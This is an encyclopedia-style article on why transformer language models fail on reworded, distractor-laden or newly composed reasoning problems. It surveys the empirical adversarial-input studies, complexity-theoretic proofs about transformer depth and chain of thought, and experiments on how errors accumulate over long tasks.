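# Brittleness of transformer reasoning to adversarial inputs and the limits of compositional generalisation

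## Transformers, multi-step reasoning and two kinds of failure

Most current language models use a neural network design called the transformer, and they learn from very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. These models now solve hard mathematical problems, but many have failed on much easier ones after a researcher reworded the question, added an irrelevant sentence, or asked for familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. Researchers study the effects of rewording and irrelevant text as robustness to adversarial inputs, and the effects of unfamiliar orders and pairings as compositional generalisation. Both bear on whether a model has learned a procedure for solving a type of problem or a collection of patterns that usually lead to the same answer.

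### How a transformer produces an answer

Before a transformer can process a text, the program cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The main operation on these vectors is attention, through which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer, a translation system, around it. For every token the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of each token it may draw on, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the "softmax" function does this), and takes the weighted sum of the values. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ standing for the length of a key, the operation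 is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the phrase "readers borrow 15 books", the vector for "15" could pick up from "borrow" that this is a number to subtract.

The original transformer ran eight such operations in parallel in each layer, and stacked layers so that later ones worked on the results of earlier ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that most large language models keep only the half of the original design that generates text. In that half, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

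Training uses the same prediction. The probability of a whole text, made up of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, is a product of next-token probabilities,

$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid \text{all tokens before } t_i)$$

and training adjusts the network so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Nothing in that score depends on how the network arrives at a prediction. Suppose that in nearly all the training text a subtraction follows the words "how many are left". A network that subtracts whenever those words occur will then score about as well as one that tracks what happened to the objects. Researchers call a rule of this sort a shortcut: it gives right answers on familiar data without carrying out the intended procedure.

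Problems with several steps are hard for a transformer because it has a fixed number of layers to compute each token. If the prompt calls for the answer alone, the model has to fit all the steps into very little computation. With a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can use each partial result when generating later tokens. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to do this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model answered at once, it gave 27. With a worked example to imitate, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

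On GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tested, but helped little or not at all on single-step problems. Extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain the gain. When the models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, their accuracy was about the same as when they answered directly, so the content of the steps apparently matters.

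A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and it needs no worked examples to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, high up until it is ground, and dry until it is drowned. One system immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then explained away the clues that didn't fit. A reasoning system considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

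### Adversarial inputs: rules and searches

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed, by a fixed rule or by a search, to expose an error that the original did not cause. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) sets two conditions on such changes. The new example must stay close to the original, and a person must still judge the listed answer to be correct, because otherwise an apparent failure may only reflect a bad question.

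Jia and Liang tried both ways of making the change, a rule and a search, on pre-transformer systems that answered questions about a paragraph. The rule altered the question's key words, attached a made-up answer, and turned the result into a statement. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected and vetted the sentences, and Jia and Liang added one, chosen at random, to the end of the paragraph. The search started from ten random common words and replaced them one at a time with whichever candidate most lowered the system's expected score. It produced gibberish that reused many of the question's words.

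The average score of four systems, measured by overlap with the correct answer, fell from about 76 to about 43 under the rule and to about 7 under the search. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 under the rule. The search targets the worst case for one model, which matters if someone might attack that model. The rule gives every model the same test and comes closer to measuring an ordinary error rate, although sentences written to resemble the question are not a representative sample of ordinary text.

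### Overreaction and underreaction

When an input is edited, a model can fail by overreacting, which means changing its answer when the correct answer is still the same, or by underreacting, which means keeping its answer when the correct one has changed. Niu and Bansal (2018) built tests for both in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. Changing "She bought a bike" to "She purchased a bicycle" should not affect a model's reply, but changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee" should affect it a great deal.

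One of their systems, which answered technical support questions, failed in both ways. It scored 5.94 for naming the right actions when given the original messages. Scores on this task are generally low because many different replies can be suitable. The altered messages were scored against the same replies as the originals. Machine-made paraphrases lowered the score to 4.25. Negating the main verb gave a score of 6.06, although the score should have fallen because the original reply no longer fitted.

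A short word problem can show all the cases:

| Version | Problem | Correct answer | Telltale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A library shelf holds 40 books. Readers borrow 15 and later return 6 of them. How many books are on the shelf? | 40 − 15 + 6 = 31 | |
| Reworded | Of the 40 books on a library shelf, readers take out 15 and afterwards bring 6 back. How many does the shelf hold now? | 31 | Any other number (overreaction) |
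| Distractor added | A library shelf holds 40 books. Nine of the library's chairs are red. Readers borrow 15 books and later return 6 of them. How many books are on the shelf? | 31 | 22, from subtracting the 9 (overreaction) |
| Relevant fact changed | A library shelf holds 40 books. Readers borrow 15 and later borrow 6 more. How many books are on the shelf? | 40 − 15 − 6 = 19 | 31 (underreaction) |

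A model that had memorised "31" for anything about this library would get the first three versions right and the fourth wrong. This is why some researchers test models on pairs of variants. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 paper, starts from maths problems that a model can already solve with its chain of thought left empty, and makes a paraphrase of each and a copy with one number slightly changed. A model that relies on memory may still give the old answer to the changed copy, while one that works the problem out should change its answer.

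Language models have shown both errors. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gives an example in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, tried to use the numbers in an irrelevant sentence. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made small changes to familiar puzzles and found that models more often than not kept the reasoning for the original. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found both errors in one set of probability problems. Models were almost perfect on most of the classic puzzles, but their scores fell by over 20% on average when new wording disguised the same structure. The set also included a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still answered "switch".

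A wrong answer to a changed problem is limited evidence of memorisation, because the model may have made an arithmetic error. The evidence is stronger when the model gives the original problem's answer or when its written steps show signs of memorisation. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), a study of smaller reasoning models, therefore checks whether the final answer changes, whether a changed number appears in the steps, and whether the structure of the reasoning adapts. It attributes the failures it found to memorised solution templates.

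Terms vary between papers. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the two kinds of input "fickle" and "obstinate" adversarial examples. Jia and Liang attribute the errors caused by their added sentences to "overstability", because the systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. Judged by its answer, though, a model misled by a distractor has overreacted, because its answer changed when the correct answer did not.

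Reducing one kind of error can worsen the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that defending image classifiers against overreaction made underreaction worse. They found small changes that altered what a picture showed, according to human judges, but did not change the output of classifiers hardened against small changes. *Balanced Adversarial Training* addresses the same problem in language by training on both synonym and antonym edits.

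### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that a model learned in other combinations. The idea comes from the linguistic principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) state the principle formally in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. For every rule $F$ that joins expressions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ into a phrase, a matching rule $G$ joins their meanings $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ into the meaning of the phrase. Someone who knows the parts and the rules can then interpret phrases they have never met. Moisio and colleagues consider it an open question whether transformers can do this, and under what conditions. The early SCAN experiments tested networks by training them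 on simple commands and holding some combinations back for the test.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, use small functions on strings of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. "Shift" moves each letter one place along the alphabet, with z becoming a. A model might train on sorting and then shifting, and be tested on the reverse order. For the string "zbc", sorting gives "bcz" and shifting then gives "cda". In the reverse order, shifting gives "acd", which sorting leaves unchanged.

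In this example, both orders give the same result if the string contains no z, so a model that ignored the order of the instructions would still be right. Random strings of six letters, the length that Pruthi and colleagues used, contain no z about 79% of the time, since $(25/26)^6 \approx 0.79$. A model can therefore score highly on a new combination without following the order of its instructions.

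### Why the failures might share a cause, and why they can come apart

A model that answers by matching problems to familiar patterns should fail on both irrelevant edits and new combinations. An irrelevant edit changes how the problem looks but not the procedure for solving it, so the match may break or the model may match a different pattern. A new combination keeps the familiar parts but changes what to do with them, so the nearest stored pattern gives the wrong result. *PHANTOM RECALL* raises the suspicion that models work this way, and according to *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), a prominent line of earlier tests used irrelevant information and changed wording to tell reasoning from pattern matching.

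*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, cites work that attributes such failures to next-token training, which favours completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning, and to attention, which can spread too thinly when a task is complex. The formula for attention illustrates the second problem. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a sentence about red chairs always contributes something to the sum, and the network must have learned to keep that contribution small.

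The link is plausible, but neither failure implies the other. The small transformers of Pruthi and colleagues that learned to give only the final output reached 100% accuracy on their training data and 90–100% on fresh strings with familiar combinations. On new combinations they fell to near zero, once the test excluded those that amounted to the same overall function as a trained one. Their inputs held a list of functions and six letters, with nothing irrelevant in them, so a failure to compose does not need a distraction to set it off. (The experiment leaves open how the same models would have coped with distractors.)

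The answer 22 to the library problem shows the reverse case. Every calculation in 40 − 9 − 15 + 6 is correct and the steps fit together, but the chairs should not have been included. A model could compose steps very well and still make this mistake. o3's attempt to use the added numbers looks like the same type of error, as far as one can judge from a single example.

Stability under edits also doesn't prove that a model follows a procedure. Niu and Bansal found that none of the edits that had disrupted their technical support systems worked on DynoNet, a program in which two agents converse to find the one entry that their databases share. By replacing the words of the conversation with random ones, they found that this was because DynoNet responded only to the names of entities. Such a system will be unaffected by any number of distractors that leave the names unchanged, but it cannot follow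 an instruction whose meaning depends on how the other words combine.

The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. Moisio and colleagues attribute much of small transformers' difficulty with new sentence structures to training sets with too few kinds of structure, and they found that greater variety was associated with better generalisation. It is much less clear that this variety would teach a model to leave irrelevant numbers, such as the number of red chairs, out of a sum.

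## Proofs about what transformers can and cannot compute

A transformer may fail to combine familiar steps because its training data had too little variety, or because its architecture cannot carry out the computation, whatever data it learns from. Experiments can't easily distinguish these explanations, because a failed training run never rules out a better one. A proof can distinguish them if it covers every possible setting of the network's parameters.

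### Composing two functions in a single layer

Function composition means applying one function to the result of another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study it with prompts that contain $n$ sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", $n$ sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", and a question about the profession of John's mother. The first $n$ sentences define a function $g$ from people to their mothers, the next $n$ define a function $f$ from people to professions, and the answer is $f(g(\text{John}))$. They prove that a single attention layer must get some of these prompts wrong once $n$ is large enough.

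The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$, the person in the question, and has to work out $f(g(x))$. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Only the bits Faye sends are counted, so Grace can tell Xavier $g(x)$. Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message has to work for every value it could take. There are $n^n$ possible functions $f$, and telling them all apart takes $\log_2(n^n) = n\log_2 n$ bits. With $n=4$, for example, there are 256 functions and Faye needs 8 bits. If she sends only 7, she has 128 different messages, so at least two functions must share one. Those two functions give different outputs for at least one input, and if $g(x)$ is that input, Xavier cannot know which output is right.

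Attention fits this picture because its output is a weighted average, and both the top and the bottom of that fraction are sums over tokens. The sums split according to who supplied the tokens:

$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'}$$

Here $F$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that adds up the contributions of Faye's tokens, and $F'$ is the single number that adds up their weights. With $H$ heads (attention operations running in parallel) and $p$ bits per number, Faye can pass on everything the layer takes from her list in $H(d+1)p$ bits. If the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could too. It must therefore fail on some prompts whenever

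$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

When $f$, $g$ and the question are random, the probability of a wrong answer is at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, where $R$ is the difference between the two sides of the inequality.

For a layer with 32 heads that each return 128 numbers at 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is $32\times129\times16 = 66{,}048$ bits. The right-hand side passes this at about $n=5{,}300$, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10,000 sentences. Just above that point, the minimum error rate the theorem guarantees is close to zero. It is about 17% at $n=10{,}000$ and never exceeds a third.

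The bottleneck arises because the token "John" has to form its query before the network has computed that the mother is Helen, so the information it retrieves from the list of professions has to suffice for any mother. A second layer could put Helen into the query. Peng and colleagues point out that $g$ plays little part in the argument, which applies equally to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer has to appear at the last token. So the theorem seems to be as much about lookup as about composition. The paper also gives examples of language models failing with far smaller lists, but the theorem can't explain those failures because the inequality doesn't hold for small $n$.

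### Results for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, for transformers in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The task is to compose $L$ functions. A transformer with $L$ layers cannot do this unless its size grows as a power of the prompt length, but one with $L+1$ layers can do it while staying very small. A single-layer transformer can also do it if it writes out $L$ intermediate steps.

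Chen and colleagues make the task hard by listing the functions in reverse order of use, so that the function needed last comes first and has the longest description. The tokens describing that function cannot attend to the later tokens that determine which of its entries will matter. When tokens can attend in both directions, about $\log L$ layers are enough.

The proof is unusual in needing no unproven assumption, but it applies only to prompts far too long to occur in practice. It requires $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. For two layers of the size used above, $Hdp$ is $2^{16}$, and the condition holds only if the prompt has at least $2^{4096}$ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem shows that an extra layer or a few written steps can make a very large difference on some tasks, but it doesn't give a length at which a real model will fail.

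Other architectures have similar limits. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves a bound of this type for models that mix standard attention with a variant that needs less computation. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves one for state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

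### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists have learned much of what they know about deeper transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of zeros and ones. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the time it needs if all the gates work in parallel. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least $k$ of its inputs are 1.

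Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. One layer of gates tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on. If the string has three 1s, gates 1, 2 and 3 switch on. The circuit then checks whether more odd-numbered than even-numbered gates are on, which takes a couple more layers however long the string is.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if each number inside it has on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. An attention layer multiplies, adds up many numbers and divides, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all three. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) shows that the limit holds even at precisions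 far beyond practical levels. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general tradeoff in which the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train at scale also keeps their computations shallow.

Proving that such a transformer cannot solve a particular problem also requires knowing that the problem lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Nobody has proved this for most problems of interest, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes strong lower bounds against these circuits as a central open problem. The negative results in the table below therefore depend on conjectures. Peng and colleagues derived the result on reachability, Merrill and Sabharwal derived those on linear equalities and satisfiability, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived the result on permutations in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

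| Problem | Task | Out of reach for large inputs if |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Track five objects through a long list of rearrangements | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$: circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$ can do more than those of fixed depth |
| Reachability | Decide whether one-way links lead from one point to another | $\mathrm{L} \neq \mathrm{NL}$: a machine with very little memory can do more if it may guess |
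| Linear equalities | Find $x$ such that $Ax=b$ | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{P}$: some problems that take polynomial time need more than fixed depth |
| Satisfiability | Decide whether a logical formula can be true | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NP}$: some problems with easily checked solutions need more than fixed depth |

Most complexity theorists believe these conjectures, but even a widely used conjecture can come into doubt. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems no method does much better than trying nearly every possible answer. The results in the table do not rely on this hypothesis, though hundreds of studies do, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

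One limit on transformers can be proved without assuming any conjecture. Real models use a fixed number of bits per number, and Li and colleagues showed that such transformers, when they round after every addition, fall into a smaller class, $\mathrm{AC}^0$, which has no threshold gates. Circuits in $\mathrm{AC}^0$ cannot compute parity, a result that goes back to the 1980s. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof. Any fixed transformer of this type that must answer without writing out intermediate steps will therefore get the parity of some strings wrong beyond a certain length.

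### What a chain of thought adds

These circuit limits apply to a model that answers in one pass, but not to one that can read its own output. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ intermediate tokens, one per gate. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs, attention fetches the two values, and the model writes the result as the next token. Every written token starts a new pass through all the layers, so the number of serial steps can grow with the problem. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on its intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine, the standard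 mathematical model of a computer.

A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Suppose the prompt has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten intermediate tokens, each 0 or 1. There are only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible chains, so a circuit can examine them all in parallel, check whether the model would have written each one, and output the answer from the one that passes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) works out this construction in detail, and the checking adds just two layers of gates. It works whenever the chain's length grows no faster than $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. With $n$ steps there would be $2^n$ chains, far too many to examine.

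Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Models that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing. A chain of thought might also help by giving the model more correct answers to learn from, so they trained some models to predict the partial results as labels without letting them read those results back. Only the models with a chain of thought solved the task well. This is good evidence that the gain comes from serial computation, at least on a task chosen to need it.

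He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study what a trained model can still do when its chain of thought is removed. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. Replacing the chain with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, limits accuracy to this ceiling, however the model was trained. Wei and colleagues likewise found that rows of dots were no substitute for written steps. For composing even permutations of five objects, the ceiling is chance, assuming again that $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$. Small transformers trained to write out the running result solved this task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 permutations, but dropped to chance when the chain was erased.

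Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition maths problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The drop shows that the models used what they had written. However, a model trained to answer in a single pass might have solved some of the problems, and nobody knows how many. The result for shuffled sentences is easier to interpret, because the model only has to read the answer off the finished chain, so the order of the sentences matters little.

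### How many steps a problem needs

Peng and colleagues proved an early lower bound on how long the chain of thought must be for a single layer to compose many functions. The number of steps must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. With the constants in their proof and the layer from the earlier example, the bound stays below one step until $n$ is about 650 million.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, obtained much stronger bounds by simplifying the model so that each head attends only to the token with the highest score. They proved that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to $N$ for parity, for the middle digit of a product of two $N$-digit binary numbers, and for the median of a list of $N$ numbers. For reachability, it must grow with the number of links times the logarithm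 of the number of points.

Even a head that attends to only one token at a time can check whether a string of $N$ symbols is all 1s without writing any tokens, because it only has to attend to a 0 if there is one. Parity does require a long chain of written tokens, and the proof fixes some of the input symbols to draw the heads' attention away from the rest. Amiri and colleagues show that this can always be done so that every vector in the network depends on only a few of the unfixed symbols. Fixing a few more symbols for each written token then determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, some symbols remain unfixed but do not affect the answer. Changing any one symbol changes the parity, so the chain cannot be that short.

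For parity, the bound matches the number of steps taken by writing down a running parity after each symbol. Multiplication needs at most about $N\log N$ steps, far fewer than the roughly $N^2$ of the schoolbook method. Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 symbols, keeping only every $k$th step of the chain, and training worked for $k$ up to about 3. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, produced chains whose length grew at least in proportion to the problem size.

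These bounds apply to the hardest input of each length, and it remains open whether a model with ordinary softmax attention could learn to use much shorter chains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on chain length are known. If the bounds carry over to such models, they limit how far developers can compress chains of thought to save money. Long problems would also need long chains, in which errors have more opportunities to accumulate.

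### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is a puzzle for the circuit theory. It is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and researchers have constructed transformers by hand that compute it, yet transformers trained on it do badly with long strings. (Older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learn it easily.) Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by sensitivity. The sensitivity $s(x,f)$ of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of symbols in $x$ that would change the output if one flipped them on their own. The average over all strings of length $n$ is

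$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s(x,f)$$

The string 10110 has three 1s, and flipping any of its five symbols makes the count even. In every string, flipping any symbol changes whether the count is odd or even, so the average sensitivity of parity is $n$, the length of the string. For majority, which is true when more than half the symbols are 1s, a flip changes the result only when the number of 1s is close to half. With 100 symbols, the average sensitivity is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first symbol.

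Hahn and Rofin then study the effect of shifting all of a transformer's parameters slightly in a random direction. They prove that for long inputs the average squared change in output is at least about $as_n(f)/2n$, however small the shift, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. As strings get longer, this bound shrinks to zero for majority but not for parity. A transformer that computes the parity of long strings is therefore surrounded by near-identical transformers that get it wrong. Training changes the parameters in small steps towards lower error, and it plausibly rarely reaches such an isolated point. Even if it comes close, the slightest deviation will cause failures on longer strings.

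In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, the effect of small nudges grew steadily with length for parity. For less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. A chain of thought removes the difficulty because each step depends on only two symbols, the next input symbol and the running parity. With such a chain, models remained stable even at lengths around 300. The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it. It covers transformers whose tokens can attend in both directions, which most language models do not allow.

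Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the data for random functions of ten symbols. The transformers filled in the rest with functions less sensitive than the true ones. This bias would make transformers more likely to underreact to changes such as an added "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning. That is speculative, because Hahn and Rofin used only strings of symbols and caution that their results do not by themselves have implications for real-world generalisation.

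### Long inputs, worst cases and training

Nearly all of these theorems concern behaviour as inputs grow, and many don't specify how long an input must be for the result to hold. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) strengthens Hahn and Rofin's result by proving that, for long enough inputs, transformers cannot learn any function for which every input has at least one symbol whose flip changes the output. Parity is such a function, but so is returning the first symbol, which transformers learn well at the lengths researchers have tried. A proof that a function is unlearnable in the limit may therefore not apply to any input a model receives in practice.

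Most of the proofs also require perfect accuracy, so a transformer that fails on one string in a billion does not count as computing the function, even though no user would notice. He and colleagues use average accuracy instead because, they note, a shallow circuit may solve all but a vanishing share of the cases of a problem outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

The proofs explain very little of the brittleness that comes from rewording and distractors. The library problem from the previous section needs two operations, $40-15+6$, and adding a sentence about red chairs makes the prompt slightly longer without adding any steps. None of the theorems predicts that this addition would cause an error. The theorems are more relevant to long compositions, but even there, too little depth is only one possible explanation for failure. Pruthi and colleagues propose the design of the benchmarks as another.

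Even if suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. Li and colleagues' construction shows that some transformer can simulate a given circuit step by step, but not that a model trained on ordinary text will do so. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) considers a task that composes $k$ functions. It proves that, for a broad class of learning methods that approximates gradient descent, the standard training method, the data or computation needed grows exponentially with $k$. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives a related result for simpler networks. A small network can represent the parity of any chosen subset of its inputs, but gradient descent cannot learn all such functions in a reasonable number of steps. This is also a worst-case result, since gradient descent always fails on some function but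 may learn most of the others efficiently.

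## Experiments that make problems longer

Most of the theorems don't establish how long a problem has to be before a real model fails on it. Researchers can measure this by keeping the procedure fixed and increasing the number of steps. Adding thirty-digit numbers requires the same carrying procedure as adding three-digit numbers, so a model that can add only the shorter ones may never have learned to carry. Or it may have learned the procedure and made one mistake in thirty columns. Researchers have found it much harder to tell these two explanations apart than to show that accuracy falls.

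### *Faith and Fate*

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early set of these tests in *Faith and Fate*, on GPT-4 and other models of the time. For each problem they drew a computation graph, which maps one procedure for solving it. Each value the procedure uses or produces is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values it depends on. To multiply 36 by 7, a pupil computes 6 × 7 = 42, writes down the 2 and carries the 4, then computes 3 × 7 = 21, adds the 4 to get 25, and joins 25 and 2 into 252. The longest path in this graph runs from the digit 6 through 42, 4 and 25 to 252. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider, but each node still needs only a small sum or product.

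Besides multiplication, Dziri and colleagues used a logic grid puzzle, in which clues about a row of houses (for example, the cat's owner lives next to the red house) determine who lives where and with which pet. They also used a task from dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from answers to smaller ones. The model must choose numbers from a list to make the largest possible total, without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 5, 4, 1 the best choice is 3 + 4 = 7. One procedure moves along the list and keeps the best total so far, which is 3, then 5, then 7, then 7 again. A shortcut that always takes the largest number available would choose 5 and then 1, for a total of 6.

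Accuracy dropped quickly with size on all three tasks. Without worked examples, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only about 4% of the time. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It did well on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed almost completely on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

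Dziri and colleagues took fragments of each test problem's graph, each consisting of a value and everything that feeds into it, and counted how often each fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from problems the model solved had occurred more often than fragments from problems it got wrong. Models also often correctly produced digits that take little computation when the full product was wrong. For example, the last digit of 36 × 7 depends only on the 6 and the 7. The researchers concluded that transformers match fragments of familiar computations instead of learning the general procedure.

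That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence from fragment counts is correlational. Fragments that occur often may also be easier, perhaps because they contain zeros or need no carrying. A model that followed the real procedure but made occasional mistakes could show the same association. GPT-3's failure on larger problems is harder to explain this way, since its accuracy dropped as soon as the problems exceeded the sizes in its training data.

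### How small errors accumulate

Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate as graphs grow. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single error makes the answer wrong. Then a answer that takes $t$ steps is correct with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step answer is correct with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$.

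Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. Under the same assumptions, the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ has about

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With $s=0.5$, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point between these two models, although one of them can handle tasks ten times as long.

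The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that many of these experiments use, shows how this affects a plot of accuracy against problem size. A stack of $N$ disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the $N-1$ smaller ones out of the way, and afterwards move them all back on top. The number of moves therefore satisfies $L(N)=2L(N-1)+1$, which gives $L(N)=2^N-1$. The chance of a perfect solution, if every move has the same independent chance of being right, is:

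| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

At 99% accuracy per move, success goes from likely to very unlikely as the puzzle grows from five disks to nine, even though the error rate per move and the procedure stay the same. A sudden collapse on such a plot therefore does not by itself show that a model has stopped following the right procedure at some size.

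### When errors are not independent

The formula $p^t$ assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it instead catches and repairs nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Any method of checking each step before the next one builds on it can have this effect, including the model's own chain of thought.

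*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system treats each move as a separate task for a language model, samples answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of the rest, and throws out responses that show warning signs. Voting makes errors much rarer. If each vote is independently right 99% of the time and there is only one wrong alternative, the odds that the right move wins are $99^k$ to 1. With $k=3$ that is about 970,000 to 1, so a million-move solution would still contain about one error on average. With $k=4$ the whole solution would be free of errors about 99% of the time.

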